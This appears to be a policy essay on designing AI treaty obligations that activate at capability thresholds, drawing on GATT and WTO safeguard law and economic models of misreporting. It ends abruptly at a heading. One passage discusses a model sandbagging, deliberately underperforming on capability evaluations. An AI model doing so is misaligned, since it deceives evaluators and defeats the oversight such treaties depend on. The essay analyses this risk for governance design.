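# Designing AI Treaty Obligations That Activate at Capability Thresholds: Lessons from Contingent Clauses in Trade Law

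## What a capability trigger is and why trade law is a guide

A capability trigger is a finding about an artificial intelligence (AI) system's abilities that brings a treaty obligation into effect. For example, a treaty might provide that when a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the state that hosts its developer must ensure that nobody can steal the model. The threshold is the level of the measured quantity at which the trigger fires. Until a model reaches it, the state has few obligations beyond the testing needed to find out whether one has.

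A term like this is a contingent clause, because it applies only when a stated condition holds. Such clauses are new to AI agreements, but governments have been writing them into trade treaties since the 1940s, and have invoked them, argued over them before tribunals and occasionally redrafted them. The recent AI proposals do not cite that record, so the comparison is an inference from a structure the two fields share. In both, governments agree in advance on what will follow if an event occurs, and later have to settle whether it has occurred.

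### If-then commitments

The idea entered AI policy through the companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop it in 2023, described it in a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. Under an if-then commitment, a developer whose model has capability X must have risk mitigations Y in place, and must delay release or further development if Y is not ready.

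In Karnofsky's worked example, the "tripwire capability" is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance (for instance, above 10 percent) of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise in the field. Once a model can do this, its developer may deploy it only where a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice. The developer must also keep the model's weights, the learned numbers that anyone with a copy can run, where terrorists would be highly unlikely to get them. A developer that cannot secure the weights this well should not deploy the model or even store it.

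Researchers use a capability evaluation, a test of what an AI system can do, to find out whether a model has the capability. The ideal test would give one group of novices the model and another group only search engines and textbooks, ask both to make and release the weapon, and count the successes. Nobody can run that experiment, but researchers can approximate it with laboratory tasks on a harmless stand-in, which is slow and expensive. More often, they ask the model biology and chemistry questions that are easier than the real task. A model that does badly on these questions is probably far from the tripwire, but a good score is much weaker evidence that a model has reached it.

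Karnofsky suggests two precautions. One is a buffer, so that the commitment takes effect when results suggest a model is near the tripwire, not only when it has plainly crossed it. The other is serious elicitation, which means trying to draw out a model's full ability during a test, since a model that looks harmless may do much better with different prompts, further training or extra tools.

A capability trigger lets people who disagree about the future accept the same text, which should appeal to governments as much as to companies. Someone who expects the capability next year gets protection soon, and someone who thinks it will never arrive gives up little beyond the cost of evaluations. When Karnofsky wrote, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published detailed frameworks of this sort, and sixteen companies had said they would have one. These were all voluntary promises, which Karnofsky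 did not expect to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities. He thought regulation would have to follow, and probably international coordination.

### What governments have proposed

Heads of government now use the language of thresholds. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland published on 21 September, asks UN member states to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The first signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, along with the President of the European Commission. By late October it had signatories from 29 countries and the Commission, according to Imane Bello's *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI They Cannot Access* (2026). Neither the United States nor China, where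 the leading developers are based, was on the original list. The Call also does not define the thresholds. Bello makes the strong objection that states cannot act together on a threshold unless they have defined it together and know when a model has crossed it.

Britain wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during the British presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails: human control, openness about risks and incidents, checks by independent experts, and public confidence that AI serves good ends. Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned of a "tipping point" at which AI improves itself without human direction. This resembles a threshold, but none of the guardrails depends on reaching it.

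The United States and China agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the two sides also expected to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews.com, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

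Even the vocabulary is unsettled. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House announced a channel for "SI incidents", short for super intelligence, while the Chinese State Council announced a channel for "AI incidents". Bello points out that a US executive order of 29 September gives "super intelligence" the same meaning as "artificial intelligence". Under that definition, the term covers every AI system, so it can no longer mark the point at which more capable systems need closer checks.

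The one substantive rule to come out of the US-China talks has no capability trigger. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent as saying the two presidents agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. That duty applies to weak and strong systems alike, so nobody has to measure a system's capability first. A capability trigger needs a defined capability, a threshold, a body to decide that a model has crossed it, and a duty more demanding than attending a meeting. So far the Call, the Compact and the US-China dialogue define none of these.

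### The trade institutions

Governments have had to build that machinery for trade. In 1947, twenty-three of them concluded the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). Each promised to keep its tariffs on listed products at or below a set ceiling, and the agreement allowed exceptions in specified circumstances. The World Trade Organization (WTO) took over the system in 1995, with the GATT as one of its core agreements.

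A WTO member that thinks another has broken the rules, or has used an exception without meeting its conditions, can take the dispute to a panel, a first-instance tribunal that usually has three members. Either side could then appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, a standing tribunal of seven. A member that loses and does not change its conduct faces WTO-authorised trade retaliation. The United States blocked new appointments to the Appellate Body until, in December 2019, it had too few members to hear appeals, which require three. By then panels and the Appellate Body had produced many long, reasoned rulings on whether a trigger's conditions had been met, whereas AI governance has nothing comparable.

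### The parts of a trigger clause

Any clause of this type has six parts. The table lists them for Karnofsky's weapons example, rewritten as a treaty clause, and for a safeguard, a temporary import restriction that WTO members may adopt when rising imports seriously injure a domestic industry.

| Part | Import safeguard | Weapons example as a treaty clause |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity measured | Imports, and the condition of the domestic industry | The help a model can give a novice |
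| Threshold | Serious injury, or the threat of it | A substantial chance of success, for instance above 10 percent |
| Evidence | Customs records, company accounts, testimony | Capability evaluations, mostly on easier tasks |
| Determination | A finding by the importing country's own authority, open to challenge before a panel | Not settled |
| Response | A higher tariff or a quota, for a limited time | Secure weights, restricted deployment, delay if neither is ready |
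| Revision | Amendment of the treaty by its members | Not settled |

The quantity and the threshold are separate choices, and drafters can get one right and the other wrong. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training exceeds 10²⁵ computing operations. That threshold is precise, but the number of operations is only a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for capability. Anthropic's original threshold for chemical and biological weapons covered a model that could "significantly help" certain groups to create and deploy them. This is closer to the actual worry but leaves a great deal of room for argument about whether a model has crossed the threshold.

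The determination, the formal finding that a trigger has or has not fired, needs its own place in the clause because experts can interpret evidence differently. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China concluded that models from Meta and Alibaba had crossed a "red line" for copying themselves. Bello recounts that Shanghai AI Laboratory later tested the same models and found that none had. If a treaty had tied a duty to self-replication without saying whose finding counted, these two Chinese institutions would have disagreed about whether the duty was in force.

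Drafters can easily put off deciding how a threshold may be revised. In April 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that "under a very literal reading" its new model already met the weapons wording, but maintained that the model did not pose the level of risk the wording was meant to capture. In May it rewrote the threshold. The company may well have been right that the old text was badly drawn. But a state that could rewrite its own threshold could postpone its duty each time it came due. A treaty still needs some way to revise thresholds, because otherwise it would hold every party to the original wording even after it stopped making sense.

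### Triggers that release and triggers that bind

Most contingent clauses in trade law are escape clauses, which release a party from a duty. The standard example is Article XIX of the GATT, the source of the safeguard. Suppose a government has promised to cap its tariff on imported steel at 5 percent. Imports surge, and domestic mills start laying off workers. The government may raise the tariff to 25 percent for a few years, but only if its investigating authority finds that the imports have caused serious injury and the other conditions hold.

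The AI clause, by contrast, contains a duty-imposing trigger, which places a new duty on a party. The host state and its developers are free to carry on until the finding, after which they must pay for security, hold back a product or perhaps halt a training run. Trade law has a few triggers like this. Under the export-competitiveness rule, for example, a developing country must phase out export subsidies for a product once the country has won a set share of world trade in that product.

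This changes which finding each party wants. A government seeking a safeguard has to present evidence, since otherwise it stays bound by its tariff promise, and it is tempted to exaggerate the injury. A government under an AI clause stays free of the obligation until someone makes a finding, so it is tempted to deny the capability or not look very hard for it. Panels in safeguard disputes have mostly examined governments that said the trigger had fired, whereas an AI tribunal would more often face a government that said it had not.

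Trade rules therefore cannot be used unchanged in an AI treaty, and some would do harm if they were. For example, a demanding standard of proof in a safeguard case makes it harder for a government to escape its promise, but in an AI case the same standard would make it easier for a government to avoid taking on a duty.

One agreement can also contain both kinds of trigger. Karnofsky notes that a voluntary if-then commitment may include an "escape clause" that lets a company stop complying if a rival outside the arrangement is close to building more capable models. If states put such a clause in a treaty, each would have reason to understate the capabilities of its own models and overstate those of its rivals' models.

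### Where the comparison weakens

Injury from trade is usually at least partly reversible. If a safeguard comes a year late, mills may have closed and people may have lost their jobs, but mills can reopen and governments can compensate workers. A government that imposes a safeguard without good grounds can withdraw it. Trade law can let disputes run because most mistakes can be corrected later.

An AI trigger that activates too late may leave nothing to correct. Once someone has copied a model's weights, no state can recall them, and Karnofsky points out that anyone who holds the weights may be able to undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. Any given capability also tends to become cheaper to produce, so more developers reach it over time. Article XIX covers a *threat* of serious injury, which is roughly the trade counterpart of Karnofsky's buffer. A buffer is helpful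 but not essential for steel, whereas a clause on weapons advice might do almost nothing without one.

The other weakness is that outsiders can't observe AI capability as directly as they can observe imports. Customs officers count goods at the border, and the exporting country usually keeps its own record of the same shipment. Governments argue much more about what import figures mean than about whether the goods arrived. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, rates models by the longest tasks they can finish at least half the time, measured by how long the tasks take humans. In May 2026 it put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at about 17 hours and warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Karnofsky thought it would probably never be possible to rule out entirely that a model has a tripwire capability.

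Those difficulties arise even when testers have access to the model, which they often lack. Developers use some models internally before releasing them, or without ever releasing them. Bello cites a September 2026 paper by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and co-authors, who warn that AI systems that automate AI research are "first used internally", possibly with no outside visibility. In a safeguard case, the government that invokes the clause has its own customs data. Under an AI clause, a private company would hold the best evidence, and the host government might not know that its duty had begun.

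## Why parties misreport, and what would make honesty pay

A government that asks for a safeguard knows better than its trading partners how badly its steel mills are doing and how hard their owners are lobbying. Economists call this private information, and they have tried to work out how a treaty can release a government from its obligations when it has a good reason without tempting others to invent one. Their answers must be adapted for AI, where a party is tempted to deny that it has crossed a capability threshold.

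### A price for escape

The simplest remedy is to charge parties for using the clause. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner 2001) models two identical countries that trade one good and set their trade barriers each period. Both do better when both keep barriers low than when both raise them, but each does best when it alone raises barriers. Firms' pressure for protection varies at random. Each government knows how much pressure it faces now, but not how much the other faces, and neither can predict the pressure in later periods. The greater the pressure, the more a government gains by breaking its promise to keep barriers low.

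If there is no escape clause, the countries can threaten to end cooperation for good after any violation. That threat holds only if

largest possible gain from cheating < δ/(1 − δ) × (P − N)

where P is the average payoff per period from cooperation, N is the payoff when both raise barriers, and δ is the weight a government gives to the next period relative to this one. If P − N is 10 and δ is 0.8, the threat is worth 40, and a shock that makes cheating worth 50 will eventually end the agreement.

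An escape clause gives governments the further option of raising barriers openly, paying a cost k, and cooperating again in the next period. Let K be the most a government would pay to stay in the agreement rather than leave for good. Suppose K is 40 and negotiators set k at 20. A government that would gain 10 from protection keeps its promise, and one that would gain 30 pays and uses the clause. With k at 2, governments would use the clause in nearly every period, and the agreement would achieve very little. With k at 60, above K, no government would use it, and the first severe shock would end the treaty. Rosendorff and Milner conclude that negotiators will choose a moderate k.

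Governments pay voluntarily because paying preserves their reputation as cooperators. The international institution only has to check the payment and tell the other parties. But this works only if the parties care about future rounds. When they care less, K falls, and they leave rather than pay a price they would once have accepted. This is a serious problem for AI, because a state that expects a decisive lead to settle the contest permanently has little use for a good reputation afterwards.

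Rosendorff and Milner also noticed that arms control agreements, such as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, mostly lack temporary escape clauses. They suggest that domestic pressure on leaders is weaker and more predictable in arms control. AI is probably closer to trade in this respect, since companies with large revenues at stake will lobby over any obligation that delays a product.

### Paying to prove the claim

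A treaty can also make a government prove its need. In *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements* (Beshkar and Bond, 2017), only the importing government can see how much political pressure it is under, but it can reveal the truth through a costly investigation. Beshkar and Bond rule out compensation to study verification alone.

The best agreement of this kind caps the tariff. Below the cap, the government may set any tariff without explanation. To go above it, the government must pay for the investigation. If the pressure proves severe enough, the government may then charge the tariff that is best for the two countries together. The required severity is higher than the government would choose, because foreigners bear part of the cost of its tariff.

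When investigations are cheap, negotiators can set a low tariff cap and let governments exceed it if they prove an exceptional need. As investigations become more expensive, the best cap stays the same or, more often, rises, because proving need would often cost more than it was worth. Letting a government choose its tariffs below the cap does less harm when its interests are close to everyone else's. Countries that can push much of a tariff's cost onto foreign exporters have interests further from everyone else's, so they should generally get lower caps and rely more on the escape clause.

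WTO members' behaviour fits this fairly well. In 2007, tariffs were below the cap in 54 percent of the product lines that Beshkar and Bond counted, while governments had adopted safeguards in only 0.16 percent. Safeguards were more common where the importer had more market power. On one measure of that power, the estimated likelihood of a safeguard rose from 0.2 percent near the bottom of the range to 0.7 percent near the top.

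An AI treaty could borrow this structure by using training compute as the cap. Developers below the cap would not have to prove anything. Above it, the duty would apply unless the developer paid for tests showing that its model lacked the dangerous capability. The main attraction is that developers, who have the best evidence, would then want to produce it. But this works only if the dangerous models exceed the cap. The expense of testing is a reason to set the cap high, but the harm that one untested model could do is a reason to set it low.

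### How trade law sets the price

Under Article XIX of the GATT, a government that adopted a safeguard was expected to compensate the exporting countries, typically by cutting tariffs on other goods. If the governments could not agree on compensation, the exporting countries could withdraw "substantially equivalent" concessions of their own, for example by raising tariffs on oranges from a country that had blocked steel imports.

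Beshkar (2009), in *Trade Skirmishes and Safeguards*, shows that this rule keeps governments honest, since a government under little pressure loses more from the retaliation than it gains from the tariff. The rule punishes more than honesty requires, and the excess is wasteful because a retaliatory tariff reduces trade and leaves the two countries jointly worse off, whereas a fine would only move money from one to the other. Compensation also became harder to arrange as tariffs fell, because the few still high enough to be worth cutting tended to protect industries already complaining about imports.

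Many governments avoided the clause. Rosendorff and Milner count 150 uses of Article XIX between 1950 and 1994, against more than two thousand uses since 1970 of antidumping rules, which let a government tax unfairly low-priced imports without compensating anyone. Governments also pressed exporting countries into "voluntary" export restraints, which had no basis in the GATT. Drafters of an AI treaty should likewise expect that if a duty is too burdensome, some parties will look for an activity the clause doesn't cover.

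The WTO's *Agreement on Safeguards*, in force since 1995, banned voluntary export restraints and made safeguards easier to use. If the parties can't agree on compensation within 30 days, the exporters may retaliate, but Article 8.3 makes them wait until the safeguard has been in effect for three years. This wait applies only if imports have risen in absolute terms, not just relative to domestic production, and the safeguard complies with the Agreement.

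The Agreement also restricts repeated use of safeguards. A safeguard can last four years, or eight with extensions, and afterwards the government generally cannot protect the same product again for as long as the first safeguard lasted, with a minimum of two years. A government that uses the clause on a weak case may therefore not have it when it has a strong one. Beshkar credits Bagwell and Staiger (2005), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, with the point that this limit may discourage false claims.

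Beshkar himself attributes the lighter penalty to the WTO's better courts. In this model, a panel reaches the right answer with some probability, and the exporters retaliate only if it rejects the safeguard. Suppose a false claim is worth 8 to a government and the panel is right 80 percent of the time. To deter false claims, the government must lose at least 10 from retaliation, because 80 percent of 10 is 8. Most honest governments escape the punishment they faced under the old rule. But if the panel is wrong too often, governments would be better off with the old rule.

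Neither theory fully matched what governments did. Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements* reports research by the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc, who found that compensation and retaliation under Article XIX declined until they "came to play a trivial role". Governments relied more on written conditions that a country had to meet and that others could challenge. If Pelc is right, the need to justify a safeguard restrained governments more than compensation and retaliation did. That is somewhat encouraging for AI, where compensation and retaliation may be very hard to enforce.

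### Reversing the calculation

These economists were not writing about AI, but their reasoning can be reversed to fit a trigger that imposes duties. Suppose a party has a model past the threshold. If it reports the model, it bears a loss C from security measures, delayed products and lost ground. If it conceals the model, others catch it with probability p, and it then bears C plus a penalty F. If they don't catch it, it loses nothing.

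Concealment therefore costs p(C + F) on average. Honesty pays when this is at least C, which means

F ≥ C(1 − p)/p

Beshkar's condition is the most similar published one, since it also weights the penalty by the chance that a tribunal will discover the truth. The table gives the smallest sufficient penalty when C is 10. The last column shows the average loss this penalty would impose on innocent parties if 5 percent of them faced a false finding.

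| Chance of detection (p) | Smallest sufficient penalty (F) | Average cost to an innocent party |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 190 | 9.5 |
| 20% | 40 | 2 |
| 50% | 10 | 0.5 |
| 80% | 2.5 | about 0.1 |

Increasing the burden that a trigger imposes makes a false safeguard claim less attractive, but in the AI case, where that burden is C, it makes concealment more attractive. When p is 20 percent, each additional unit of C requires four additional units of penalty to deter concealment. A treaty that requires a six-month pause will therefore need much stronger enforcement than one that requires better security for model weights.

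False findings limit how far drafters can compensate for weak detection with harsher penalties. At a detection rate of 20 percent, an innocent party loses 2 on average, a fifth of the cost of the duty. If a false finding also forces it to carry out the duty, the average loss is 2.5. With twenty innocent parties, the treaty would wrongly punish about one in each round, and that party would lose the full 40. States that never expect to build such a model might reasonably refuse to sign. If the detection rate is only 5 percent, an accusation is no evidence of guilt, because guilty and innocent parties are equally likely to be accused.

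The inequality probably understates the penalty needed, because it leaves out what a party gains before it is caught. If the party keeps a head start worth G even after being caught misreporting, the penalty must be at least (C(1 − p) + G)/p. With C at 10, p at 20 percent and G at 5, that is 65 instead of 40. If the head start is large enough, no realistic penalty will deter misreporting.

The calculation also assumes that the party knows what its model can do. A developer that never runs the tests can truthfully say it has found nothing, so there needs to be a separate penalty for skipping them.

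### Would anyone impose the penalty?

A penalty deters only if the party expects to suffer it. The US tariffs on steel and aluminium are a useful warning and a rare trade case in which a government has reason to deny that a clause applies. If the tariffs are safeguards, the exporting countries have rights to compensation and retaliation. The United States maintains that they are national security measures and so give no basis for either, according to Freight News' *WTO members review safeguard actions exchange views on measures affecting steel products*.

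India told the WTO in May 2025 that the US steel and aluminum duties were "in essence, safeguard measures" and reserved its right to retaliate, as Third World Network reported. Japan and the United Kingdom also proposed retaliation. Monicken (2025), in *India, Japan, UK propose retaliation for U.S. steel, aluminum duties*, called these notices largely procedural. Global Trade Alert's database entries *India* (2025) and *Japan* (2025) list no date for the proposed retaliation to take effect. In June 2026, Japan's trade ministry was still pursuing consultations over the US measures and considering a WTO case (METI, 2026).

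This shows how slowly even large economies move against the United States when retaliation would hurt their own importers. The threats were not necessarily empty, because a threat can help in negotiations even if no one carries it out. Rosendorff and Milner point out that governments often settle disputes before retaliation begins.

States would be just as reluctant to impose an AI penalty, and in some ways more so. Many of the states that would have to punish the United States or China depend on them for trade, security or AI itself. Expelling an offender from the treaty would free it from the duty that everyone wanted it to accept. Trade law also limits retaliation to an equivalent amount. If an AI treaty did the same by limiting F to C, honesty would be worthwhile only when the chance of detection was at least 50 percent.

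Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a pact between rivals can do without trust if cheating is easy enough to detect and its consequences are severe enough. Under the inequality, more of one makes up for less of the other, so raising the chance of detection from 20 to 50 percent cuts the necessary penalty from 40 to 10. Between great powers, improving detection is probably a better use of effort than threatening a penalty of 40 that nobody believes in.

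### Rewarding disclosure

The parties could instead reward reporting. If a party that reports receives a reward R, the necessary penalty falls to (C(1 − p) − R)/p. With C at 10 and detection at 20 percent, a reward of 6 reduces the penalty from 40 to 10, and a reward of 8 removes the need for one. But someone has to provide the reward for every honest report, whereas a penalty that deters misreporting doesn't have to be imposed. The reward could be help with securing model weights, or leniency for a party that comes forward late.

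The most valuable reward for honest reporting may be a matching duty on rivals. Wagman observes that restraint is rational only if each side is confident that the other is also constrained. Suppose 6 of the 10 units in C are a party's expected losses to competitors who carried on. If its report also bound competitors with comparable models, C would fall to 4 and the necessary penalty to 16, without anyone paying a subsidy.

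However, rewards can bring back the problem of false claims seen in trade. A state that is behind might announce that it has crossed the threshold to slow the leaders down. A developer with a weak model could accept security duties that cost it little and collect the technical help. Someone would therefore have to verify claims of crossing the threshold as well as denials. The reward should also be smaller than C, or reaching the dangerous capability could become profitable.

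### State, developer and model

The analysis so far treats "the party" as a single actor, but the treaty would bind a state while a company held the evidence. If foreign governments penalised the state for concealing evidence and the state did not pass the penalty on, the company would have an incentive to conceal, because it would bear the burden of reporting but not the penalty.

A government can fine a company on its own territory far more credibly than other governments can punish a great power. A treaty could therefore require each state to inspect its developers and punish concealment under domestic law. A state that failed to do this, or that hid what it knew, would itself face a penalty. This arrangement is weakest when a government wants the model as much as the company does, perhaps for its armed forces, because it can keep detection low by asking few questions.

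Safeguard investigations rarely have this difficulty. Steelmakers who want protection hand over their accounts because they want the authority to find injury, and importers and foreign exporters can respond with their own evidence. In an AI case, the people most willing to come forward would be employees, competitors and foreign governments, and competitors in particular could gain from a false accusation.

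The model is not a party to the treaty, and neither a fine nor a tariff gives it a reason to perform honestly. If it sandbags, meaning that it deliberately underperforms on a capability evaluation, its developer may sincerely report a false result. Treating this as concealment would punish the developer for something it did not know. But if sandbagging were always an excuse, developers would have less reason to look for it. Under a fairer rule, liability would depend on whether the developer had carried out the elicitation that the treaty required.

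## Triggers defined in words

Article XIX of the GATT sets out the conditions for a safeguard without numbers. Unforeseen developments, together with the government's own trade commitments, must have led to increased imports, and those imports must cause or threaten serious injury to domestic producers. The Agreement on Safeguards repeats most of this and lists evidence that the investigating authority has to examine. Negotiators often find words easier to agree on than figures, and those working on AI probably will too, but tribunals then have to decide what the words mean.

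The biggest test of the safeguard wording involved steel. In June 2001 the US Trade Representative asked the International Trade Commission (ITC), which investigates US safeguard claims, to examine steel imports. As Sykes (2004) recounts in *The Persistent Puzzles of Safeguards*, the ITC divided the products among 27 industries. It found that imports had injured or threatened eight of them, found no injury or threat in fifteen, and split evenly on four. The president adopted ten safeguards in March 2002. Eight WTO members challenged them in *US – Steel Safeguards* (2003) and won against all ten, though not on every condition.

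### Unforeseen developments

This condition had a clear purpose in 1947, when negotiators had just cut their tariffs and expected a new organisation to replace the GATT within a few years. A government could suspend a tariff cut if it let in far more imports than its negotiators could reasonably have expected. In 1951 Czechoslovakia objected when the United States withdrew a tariff cut on women's felt hats. A working party of GATT members accepted that the American negotiators could not have foreseen how far fashion would shift towards velour.

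The condition became much harder to apply as the GATT stayed in force past its expected replacement. Sykes asks whose expectations count when a product has been through several rounds of tariff cuts, and what a government should do if most of the negotiators are dead. Governments gradually stopped applying the condition, and both US law and the Agreement on Safeguards omitted it.

The first two WTO panels to consider the "unforeseen developments" condition concluded that it no longer applied. In 1999 the Appellate Body overruled both, because Article XIX was still in force and a tribunal could not treat some of its words as redundant. Zhou and Fang (2023), in *'Unforeseen Developments' Before and After US*, searched the negotiating record and found that governments had barely discussed the condition. Mexico proposed writing it into the new agreement, but nobody took up the proposal. The negotiators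 may simply have overlooked that the old article could continue to apply alongside the new text. Governments went on to lose case after case on this condition.

In the steel case, the United States cited the Asian financial crisis, the collapse of steel demand in the former Soviet Union, strong demand at home and a rising dollar. The panel accepted that the two foreign crises were unforeseen when the last round of tariff negotiations ended in 1994, and that the other two factors counted in combination with them. But the ITC had described effects on the steel market in general, without showing how these events increased imports of each product that the president had protected. The Appellate Body agreed that the measures therefore violated WTO rules.

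An AI duty should not depend on whether the negotiators foresaw a development, since a dangerous model is just as dangerous if they expected it. But the history of "unforeseen developments" shows the risk of using words whose meaning depends on the circumstances of drafting. "Frontier model" and "widely available tools" could go out of date much faster than that phrase did.

### Increased imports

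Argentina had compared footwear imports in 1991 and 1995 and found an increase. But imports had been falling since 1994, and the result depended on the starting year. Argentina replied that "increased imports" simply means that imports have become greater.

In *Argentina – Footwear* (1999), the WTO Appellate Body rejected this reading. Article XIX covers a product that "is being imported" in increased quantities, and the Appellate Body took the present tense to mean that the authority had to examine recent imports. The increase had to be "recent enough, sudden enough, sharp enough, and significant enough" to cause or threaten serious injury. The Appellate Body said that judging this was not merely a mathematical question, and it set no number of months or percentage.

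The steel panel had to apply that formula product by product. These are four of its findings, from the figures that Sykes reproduces:

| Product | Earlier rise | Most recent change | Had imports increased? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot-rolled bar | 52.5% from 1996 to 2000 | Down 28.9% | Not adequately shown |
| Stainless steel rod | 25% from 1999 to 2000 | Down 31.3% | Not adequately shown |
| Reinforcing bar | Tripled | A smaller decline | Yes |
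| Stainless steel bar, relative to domestic production | 19.3 percentage points from 1999 to 2000 | Down 3.3 points | Yes |

A large recent fall in imports defeats the claim and a small one doesn't, which is a reasonable enough pattern. But a government that saw imports fall by 15 percent during its investigation could not have known whether it could go ahead. Sykes also finds it odd that a safeguard, which can last eight years and is supposed to help an industry adjust to long-term change, should depend so heavily on the latest few months of data.

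Requiring a sudden increase in capability would be harmful in an AI treaty. Developers might reach a dangerous capability through a dozen small improvements, and the duty would never begin. The trigger should depend on the level of capability a model has reached, however gradually it got there.

### Serious injury

The Agreement on Safeguards defines serious injury as "a significant overall impairment" in the position of a domestic industry. It also lists factors that the authority must evaluate, including sales, production, productivity, capacity utilisation, profits and employment. Argentina lost on this condition as well, because its authority had not evaluated capacity utilisation or productivity. Evaluating every listed factor is required but not sufficient, because the authority must also judge the industry's overall position. It can find serious injury even if some indicators are not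 falling.

Tribunals have said little about how bad an industry's overall condition must be to count as serious injury. In a dispute over lamb, the Appellate Body found the ITC's reasoning inadequate partly because prices had risen towards the end of the period and were generally higher than four or five years earlier. In the largest case, over steel, the panel did not rule on serious injury, the vaguest of the conditions, because it had already found enough other faults with the safeguards.

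The list itself would be worth copying. A government that wants to deny that a model is dangerous could leave out the test most likely to show that it is. If the treaty named the tests, outsiders could at least notice that one was missing.

### Causation

Finally, the authority must show that the imports caused the injury, and must not attribute harm from other causes to them. Sykes argues that this requirement often makes no economic sense. Suppose American steelmakers' costs rise, so they produce less and buyers import more steel. The higher costs caused both the domestic industry's decline and the rise in imports. The quantity of imports, like the price, is a result of supply and demand, not an independent cause of changes in the market.

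Panels have mostly looked for what they call "coincidence", meaning that imports rise while the industry's indicators fall. They also compare prices and other conditions of competition, and then check whether the authority has separated the other causes. In a dispute over wheat gluten, US imports rose by 38 percent while domestic producers expanded capacity by 68 percent. The Appellate Body held that the ITC had not adequately separated the effects of the two. But as Sykes points out, the producers may have added that capacity to meet demand that imports then captured, in which case the excess capacity was part of the harm from imports.

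The steel panel faulted the causation analysis for nine of the ten safeguards. For hot-rolled bar, it accepted a link between imports and injury but thought the ITC had dealt too briefly with rising production costs. According to the WTO's *US – Steel Safeguards* summary, the Appellate Body reversed the causation findings on two products and declined to rule on the other seven because the safeguards had already failed on other grounds, including that the United States had exempted Canada, Mexico, Israel and Jordan from the tariffs without properly showing that imports from everywhere else met the conditions. The causation question, the hardest in the case, was still unsettled when the United States withdrew the safeguards in December 2003, and it never received a final ruling.

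### Incoherent conditions or careless reasoning

By 2016, ten WTO disputes had reached a ruling under the Agreement on Safeguards, and the government defending the safeguard had lost every one. Sykes had predicted something like this in *The safeguards mess* (2003), which argues that the conditions for imposing a safeguard are incoherent and that the Appellate Body made them worse. On this view, even a careful government cannot satisfy the clause, because nobody can tell it what compliance requires.

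Zhou and Fang reply that governments mostly reasoned badly. In several cases the authority did not discuss unforeseen developments, and in others it named an event without explaining why nobody had foreseen it. Argentina (in a dispute over peaches) and Ukraine (in one over cars) described the rise in imports itself as the unforeseen development, when they were supposed to explain what had caused the rise.

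These governments failed to explain their decisions adequately. A panel may not redo the investigation, so it has to rely on the authority's published report. In the steel case, the United States argued that the report needed only a logical basis for its conclusions. The WTO Appellate Body required a "reasoned and adequate explanation", and conceded that an authority might do the analysis correctly and still lose because it had not set it out. The ten defeats therefore don't prove that imports had left the industry unharmed in each case.

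Gnutzmann-Mkrtchyan and Lester (2017), in *Does Safeguards Need Saving?*, count 147 safeguards adopted between 1995 and April 2015. Other governments challenged only 26, and only ten of those challenges produced a ruling. The challengers won all ten, but this may be less remarkable than it looks. Governments tend to bring cases they expect to win, and over 90 percent of all WTO claims succeed. If each challenge had a 90 percent chance of success, ten wins in a row would happen about a third of the time.

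In 2021 a panel finally found that a government had met the unforeseen-developments test. The United States had restricted imports of solar cells, and the ITC had written a ten-page supplement on unforeseen developments. The ITC argued that American negotiators had not foreseen that China would adopt industrial policies and support programmes favouring solar manufacturing, that these would create far more capacity than China needed, or that Chinese producers would expand in other countries after the United States imposed duties on their exports. China appealed to the Appellate Body, which had no members left to hear the case.

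Zhou and Fang think the panel in the solar case was much too lenient. They note that while China was negotiating to join the WTO, it was already promoting its energy sector, in a five-year plan of 1986, and solar power specifically, in the 1990s. But if the solar ruling was wrong, no government had properly passed the test by the end of 2022. The European Union had two decades of rulings to learn from when it restricted steel imports. It persuaded a panel that the developments were unforeseen, but failed to show how they had increased imports. The panel thought this would have been fairly easy to fix. Even so, carelessness is a less convincing explanation for the EU's failure than for the failures of governments that never discussed the test.

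Sykes's argument is strongest on causation, though economists can make the question answerable. Gnutzmann-Mkrtchyan and Lester divided the fall of about 83.5 percent in Ukrainian car production from 2008 to 2010 among three changes. Weaker demand lowered production by 50 percentage points and problems in domestic supply lowered it by 99, while changes in import supply raised it by 65. The exact figures depend on assumptions about how strongly buyers and sellers respond to prices, but under a wide range of assumptions imports did not cause the fall. This agrees with the panel's earlier ruling against Ukraine.

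The method works because it replaces "did imports cause the injury?" with "did conditions of foreign supply cause it?" Sykes knew of this approach and agreed that it was coherent. But the treaty doesn't specify it over other coherent approaches, some of which would let a government act when the original shock was domestic. Better explanations would have saved some safeguards on the other conditions, but only the drafters could settle which causes should count.

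In an AI treaty, the duty to explain should also cover findings that a capability threshold has not been reached. Safeguard panels in trade law review a government's finding that the conditions for a safeguard are met. If an AI treaty copied that arrangement, an inspector who found a dangerous capability would have to justify every step of the reasoning, while a state that found none could report that without explaining why.

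### Whether defeat deterred governments

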